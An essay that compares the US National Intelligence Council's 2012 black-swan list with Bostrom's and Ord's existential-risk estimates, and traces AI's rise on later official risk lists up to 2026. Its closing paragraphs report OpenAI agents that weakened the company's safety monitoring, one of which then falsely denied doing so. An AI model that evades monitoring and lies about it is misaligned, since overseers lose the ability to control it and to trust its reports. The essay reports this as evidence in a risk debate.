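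The Iranian shock that did arrive was a war, whereas the only black swan that named Iran was a favorable one. The NIC warned in the executive summary that the Middle East faced a "highly unstable future" if the Islamic Republic survived and was able to develop nuclear weapons, but it did not include this scenario among the black swans.

The NIC's last entry was about a collapse or sudden retreat of US power. The United States has retreated selectively from institutions and aid, closing its foreign aid agency in 2025 and leaving WHO in January 2026. Many of its allies also doubt its commitments more than they did in 2012. But it has not withdrawn from the world, as its blockade of Iranian shipping in the same war shows.

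### Disruption to states or permanent loss to humanity

Nothing in the third column of the table comes close to an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's measure. He wrote that the Black Death, smallpox and both world wars had left the long-term fate of the species unchanged. By WHO's estimate, COVID-19 killed about 0.2 percent of humanity in its first two years. It also closed borders and schools across most of the world and caused the deepest global recession since the Second World War. An official responsible for a country would call the pandemic one of the major events of the century, and Bostrom could agree without counting it as an existential catastrophe.

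The two measures overlap more than this suggests. Ord calls a condition a "risk factor" if it would rarely end humanity by itself but makes other catastrophes more likely, and war between great powers is a leading example. Someone who cared only about extinction would therefore have reason to follow several of the NIC's political entries. A US retreat might weaken arms control and disease monitoring, and a nationalistic China might make a great-power war more likely. An official who cared only about national survival would also have to count human extinction as a national disaster.

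People still disagree about how much worse extinction is than the worst disaster a country could recover from. Two of the natural hazards show why the answer matters.

At one crippling storm per century, the chance of at least one between 2012 and 2030 is about 16 percent. At Bostrom's rate of one impact in 500,000 years, the chance of being hit by an asteroid at least a kilometer across in the same period is about 0.0036 percent. If the asteroid killed all 7.1 billion people alive in 2012, the expected toll would be 0.0036 percent of that number, or about 256,000. A storm would have the same expected toll if it killed about 1.6 million people, so any deadlier storm would be the greater danger.

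The assumption overstates the asteroid's toll, since most impacts of this size would not cause extinction. Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet is much lower and comes to about 1 in 5.6 million over 18 years. The table below shows both versions, first for people alive in 2012 and then with the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives from Bostrom's 2013 paper.

| Chance of extinction by asteroid, 2012–2030 | Lives counted | Expected loss | Storm deaths needed to match it |
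|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0036% (every 1 km impact is fatal to all) | 7.1 billion | 256,000 | 1.6 million |
| 0.000018% (from Ord's estimate) | 7.1 billion | 1,300 | 8,000 |
| 0.0036% | 10<sup>16</sup> | 360 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| 0.000018% | 10<sup>16</sup> | 1.8 billion | 11 billion |

If only living people count, the storm probably deserves more attention. The figure of 8,000 is somewhat too low, because it leaves out people who would die in impacts that humanity survived, but a long blackout across a continent could plausibly kill more than that. After Hurricane Maria cut off Puerto Rico's electricity in 2017, an official study attributed nearly 3,000 deaths to the hurricane and its aftermath, on an island of little more than 3 million people. If future generations count in full, impacts deserve more attention, because even on Ord's low estimate the storm would matter as much only if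 it killed more people than were alive.

The workshop at Oak Ridge took the first view without arguing for it. The second view is also awkward, because it would require a government to rank a 1 in 5.6 million chance above almost any disaster that its citizens could survive. Many people who care about future generations would not accept that ranking.

### Eighteen years or a century

The choice of time horizon only modestly changes the relative likelihood of hazards that strike at a steady rate. The storm is about 4,600 times as likely as the asteroid over 18 years, and about 3,200 times as likely over a century.

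A longer horizon matters more for technologies that are still developing. Most of Ord's total comes from dangers that barely existed when he wrote, which he could include because he gave them a hundred years to develop. An official looking 18 years ahead might reasonably expect most of that danger to come later. But the short horizon only partly excuses leaving such dangers out. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, spread evenly over the century, is still about 1 in 160 over 18 years. The risk would be lower in the early years if the danger grows with the technology, but even at a tenth of that figure it would be far more likely than the asteroid. The NIC's reviewers had also already warned it about underestimating how fast things change.

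### Whether to publish probabilities

Ord gave a number for every entry, while the NIC gave none. Three months before Global Trends 2030 came out, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock criticized the NIC's habit of omitting numbers in *Trending Upward* (2012), an article in the magazine Foreign Policy. They reviewed the earlier editions and counted 220 uses of "could" in the 2025 edition alone. They wrote that when readers are asked what "could" means, their answers range from almost zero to more than 50 percent. The NIC had recently begun to attach a scale to such words in other documents, but not in Global Trends.

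They also described a forerunner of the black swan table, a page of "significant discontinuities" in the edition that looked ahead to 2015. These included turmoil in Egypt, which had happened, and an alliance of China, India and Russia, which had not. The page listed so many possibilities that somebody could always point to one and say that the NIC had predicted it. The same complaint could be made about the 2012 table, which uses "could" seven times and lists two opposite outcomes under China.

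Horowitz and Tetlock recommended that each contributor give a numerical probability for each outcome, and that the NIC average these estimates and track their accuracy over decades. They also wanted each scenario to come with early signs, so that policymakers could tell whether it was becoming more likely. Their evidence came from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. In its first year, the best combination of methods improved accuracy by about 60 percent over a simple average of the crowd's forecasts. Both men disclosed that they were on the winning team.

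The main weakness in their case is that the longest forecasts in that tournament covered about two years. Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts found that accuracy fell sharply for predictions more than a year ahead, according to The Washington Times (2012). Horowitz and Tetlock conceded that 15 to 20 years might be too far ahead to forecast. They thought that limit would be worth knowing, just as a driver who knows how far the headlights reach knows how fast it is safe to go.

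*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether accuracy was the right goal, because officials who act on a forecast may change the future and make the forecast wrong. The blogger also doubted that small gains in accuracy would improve policy, and feared that numbers would give officials false confidence. The first point makes forecasts harder to score, especially for disasters that governments can prevent, but much less so for solar storms, which no policy can stop. The dispute over Ord's table gives some support to the fear of false confidence, since readers could not tell how Ord had reached the largest figures.

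Later research supports expressing probabilities as numbers, at least for short-term forecasts. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. But officials may not want numbers. Although Henry Kissinger asked for "betting odds" in 1973, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals for *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* and found that two of the main obstacles to crowdsourcing were decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates and bureaucratic politics.

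On balance, the NIC should have given at least rough probability ranges, because nobody can grade its list without them. Its own entry on solar storms contained the material for one. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who had given a severe pandemic a 50 percent chance by 2030 would now score 0.25, and one who had given it 5 percent would score about 0.90. The NIC's pandemic entry cannot be scored because it gave no probability, so we cannot treat the pandemic as proof of skill or count the five events that have not happened as errors.

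The NIC's table of black swans included two developments that went on to matter, a pandemic and the growing danger of nuclear threats. It omitted a major war in Europe and a war with Iran, though other parts of the report discussed the risk of conflict.

No comparable check exists for an estimate of extinction risk. If Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century is right and the risk is spread evenly, humanity had about a 98.7 percent chance of surviving from the book's publication in 2020 until now. If the true figure is 1 in 18, the chance was about 99.6 percent. Survival was almost equally likely either way, so it provides very little evidence about which figure is better. A longer period of survival would not prove that the danger had been imaginary either. Bostrom counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people involved feared that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists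 now know that it could not have, but the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew then.

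## Artificial intelligence in the 2012 report and in later official lists

AI is not among the eight black swans, but it appears elsewhere in Global Trends 2030. The National Intelligence Council gave disruptive technologies their own section in that edition, and it sought input from entrepreneurs and consultants in Silicon Valley and Santa Fe as well as from the government laboratories.

### Data, robots and bots

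On page 85, the NIC discussed the enormous data sets that governments and companies were collecting. It mentioned that AI might help to sort them, and called progress highly uncertain. Its "technology wild card" was quantum computing, which uses the quantum states of particles to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers.

The NIC expected more from robots (pages 87–88). More than 1.2 million industrial robots were already in use, and by 2030 newer robots might end the need for human labor in some factories. Full automation could then become cheaper than moving production to poorer countries, and robots might hold down wages in those countries too. One limit on robots was their lack of intelligence.

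Global Trends 2030 discusses bots, programs that carry out automated tasks online, on page 52 and self-driving cars on page 89. The NIC thought such cars could reduce congestion and accidents and let people work while commuting. It also reported a fear that terrorists would use civilian drones to deliver explosives.

In the passages on robots and vehicles, the harm comes from employers who no longer need workers or from people who misuse a machine. Ten years earlier, Bostrom had listed a different kind of danger, a badly programmed superintelligence that could kill people without anyone misusing it.

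Critics can therefore accuse the NIC of missing AI as a source of disruption by 2030 and of missing it as an existential risk. These are different failures, because a technology can upset labor markets and armies without threatening human survival. If AI became a threat to survival only in 2080, a report about 2030 could reasonably omit it.

### The case for leaving AI out

By 2012, AI had a poor record. Researchers had promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and funders had twice lost patience and cut their support. The best-known recent success was IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could do little else.

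In the fall of 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an annual image-recognition contest with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. This result began the current era of AI, but it came too late for the NIC, which had already consulted widely on a draft and published its report about two months after the contest. Few people outside the field noticed the result at the time.

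Intelligence analysts also rely heavily on precedent. The Soviet Union had collapsed, South Korea and Taiwan had become democracies as they grew richer, and a solar storm had disrupted telegraph lines in 1859. No machine had escaped human control in a way that threatened a country, so an analyst who wrote about that possibility would have had to rely on argument alone.

A survey from the same period weakens another possible excuse, the report's short horizon. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. A straight line between those points gives about 28 percent by 2030.

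Some of the groups had attended conferences on human-level AI, so they may have been unusually optimistic about progress. But Müller and Bostrom also surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers in the field, of whom 29 replied. Their median estimates of the chance of human-level AI were 10 percent by 2024 and 50 percent by 2050, which implies about 19 percent by 2030 if the chance rises steadily between those dates. On average, they gave an 8 percent chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying 19 percent by 8 percent gives about 1.5 percent.

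That is close to the NIC's own estimate of about 2 percent for a massive Puerto Rico earthquake by 2030, and the Oak Ridge workshop shortlisted the resulting tsunami. The comparison may overstate the risk from AI by 2030, because a catastrophe might come decades after the machines that caused it. Müller and Bostrom published their survey too late for the NIC to read it, but the NIC could have asked the same questions, and the answers would not have justified dismissing AI as too remote.

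### The case that it was a mistake

Arguments for worrying about AI had been in print for decades by 2012. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, with a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In November 2012, weeks before the NIC's report came out, newspapers covered plans for a center at Cambridge University to study extinction risks, including AI.

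The NIC was also willing to speculate. Its table included a democratic China and an Iran that gave up its nuclear ambitions, neither of which was a forecast. It could have added "much more rapid progress in AI", modelled on its own entry "much more rapid climate change", without believing in superintelligence. The NIC described black swans as discrete events, but this does not explain the omission of AI, since climate change is not a discrete event either.

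The evidence available in 2012 would have supported such an entry. The NIC had called progress in AI highly uncertain, which meant that it might be fast as well as slow. It had also identified intelligence as a limit on what robots could do, so the obvious next step was to ask what would happen if that limit disappeared. The NIC had a further reason to ask, because academic reviewers had found that earlier editions tended to underestimate rates of change.

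The case for an entry on extinction is weaker, given the NIC's readers and its short horizon. But the Oak Ridge workshop excluded extinction-level events because they are rare, and that reason does not fit AI well. AI has no geological record from which to calculate a recurrence interval.

### From lost jobs to "runaway AI"

By the next edition, *Global Trends: Paradox of Progress* (2017), which looked ahead to 2035, AI had made it into the summary. The NIC wrote that automation and AI "threaten to change industries faster than economies can adjust". It expected them to displace workers and to close off the usual route for poor countries to develop, which is to attract factories with cheap labor. The NIC had raised this worry about robots in 2012, but now applied it to whole economies and stated it more urgently.

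Global Trends 2040, published in 2021, went further and distinguished narrow AI, which solves particular problems, from artificial general intelligence, which might one day match or exceed human understanding. It also included a short passage on existential risks, with "runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war" as man-made examples. All four have counterparts near the top of Bostrom's 2002 list. The NIC described such events as unlikely, hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but thought that identifying them in advance could make societies more resilient.

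The 2040 edition covered about 20 years, much like the 2012 one, so a short horizon alone cannot explain why AI appears as an existential risk only in the later report. Opinion about AI had changed between the two reports. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014, and in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

The passage carried limited authority. The National Intelligence Council wrote in the introduction that the report gave its own perspective and was not the coordinated view of the intelligence community or a statement of US policy. The passage gave no probability for runaway AI and did not explain how it might happen.

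### Congress asks for a list

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defense bill. The act defined a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's, which also covers some catastrophes that people survive.

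The Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to report on such risks every ten years. Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. It also asked for a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones. Both requests differed from the NIC's practice in 2012.

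The research organization RAND carried out the assessment for the department. Henry Willis and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six hazards, all of which appear in some form in Ord's table.

| Hazard | NIC, 2012 | Ord, 2020 | RAND, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severe climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
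| Artificial intelligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asteroids and comets | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervolcanoes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solar storms | Yes | No | No |
| Political and economic shocks | Yes | No | No |

The RAND researchers concluded that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, because of hazards that human activity influences. They thought AI could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. For example, it might give a commander bad advice during a nuclear crisis or help someone design a pathogen. They also thought AI could destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and might leave humans without control over their own affairs.

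The idea that AI amplifies other hazards connects official lists with lists of existential risks more closely than anything in the 2012 report, because an official who doubts that machines will ever seize power can still worry about what people will do with them. It also makes AI hard to compare with the other hazards, since a pandemic that someone designed with the help of AI could count as either an AI risk or a pandemic risk.

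### The closure of the Strategic Futures Group

When Tulsi Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group and ended the Global Trends series, her office, ODNI, said the group had "neglected to fulfill the purpose it was created for", according to Straight Arrow News. ODNI described the group's main role in a fact sheet as producing one report every four years. The closure was part of a wider reorganization that ODNI said would shrink the office by more than 40 percent by the end of the 2025 fiscal year and save over $700 million a year.

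Critics suspected another motive. Former officials told The New York Times that the draft's discussion of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. The former intelligence officer Paul Pillar wrote in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* that earlier editions had correctly anticipated possibilities such as global pandemics and increased migration.

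Outsiders cannot judge whether the unpublished draft was biased. Pillar's argument supports keeping some kind of body that looks far ahead, but the quality of earlier editions cannot show that this draft was sound. Cost is a weak reason to close the group, because a small team that writes one report every four years can account for very little of $700 million.

The NIC itself still exists, and ODNI (2026) credited it with preparing that year's Annual Threat Assessment. But that assessment surveys present threats and does not replace a study that looks 20 years ahead. The latest public Global Trends report dates from 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

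### AI on the lists of 2026

The World Economic Forum, a private foundation, publishes a widely read ranking of global risks each January. For the 2026 edition, it asked more than 1,300 experts to rate the severity of risks over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years, near the bottom of the list, and fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two periods. The Forum's definition of this risk covers harm to individuals, businesses and economies as well as larger disasters, so the ranking is weak evidence about extinction risk.

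On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, so the title on its own does not show that the government has adopted Bostrom's concern.

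AI has long since surpassed what the NIC described. The NIC had hoped that it might help people sort large data sets. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, though CNN reported that a Copenhagen team had already made much the same discovery. The programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. The NIC had expected machines to replace people in factories first, but some of the fastest changes have come in desk work.

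AI's wider economic effects are still modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3 percent, and called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Nothing AI has done so far has been as disruptive as COVID-19. Even so, the charge that the NIC missed AI as a source of disruption is largely justified, with four years of its forecast period left. AI has led a president to seek commitments from six of the world's most powerful companies, and it deserved more than a hopeful mention under data processing. The mistake lies as much in the technology section as in the table, because the NIC used that section to describe what machines might be able to do by 2030.

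The evidence on existential risk is much less decisive. Official bodies now include AI on lists of such risks, but they have mostly adopted arguments that philosophers and computer scientists made first, so their agreement adds little independent support. The behavior of AI systems is better evidence. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

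In 2012 a skeptic could have answered Bostrom that no machine had ever worked around the people supervising it. That is no longer true, but a skeptic can still doubt that such a system could overpower humanity. Ord and the critic who put the risk at 1 in 2,000 disagree most on this point.
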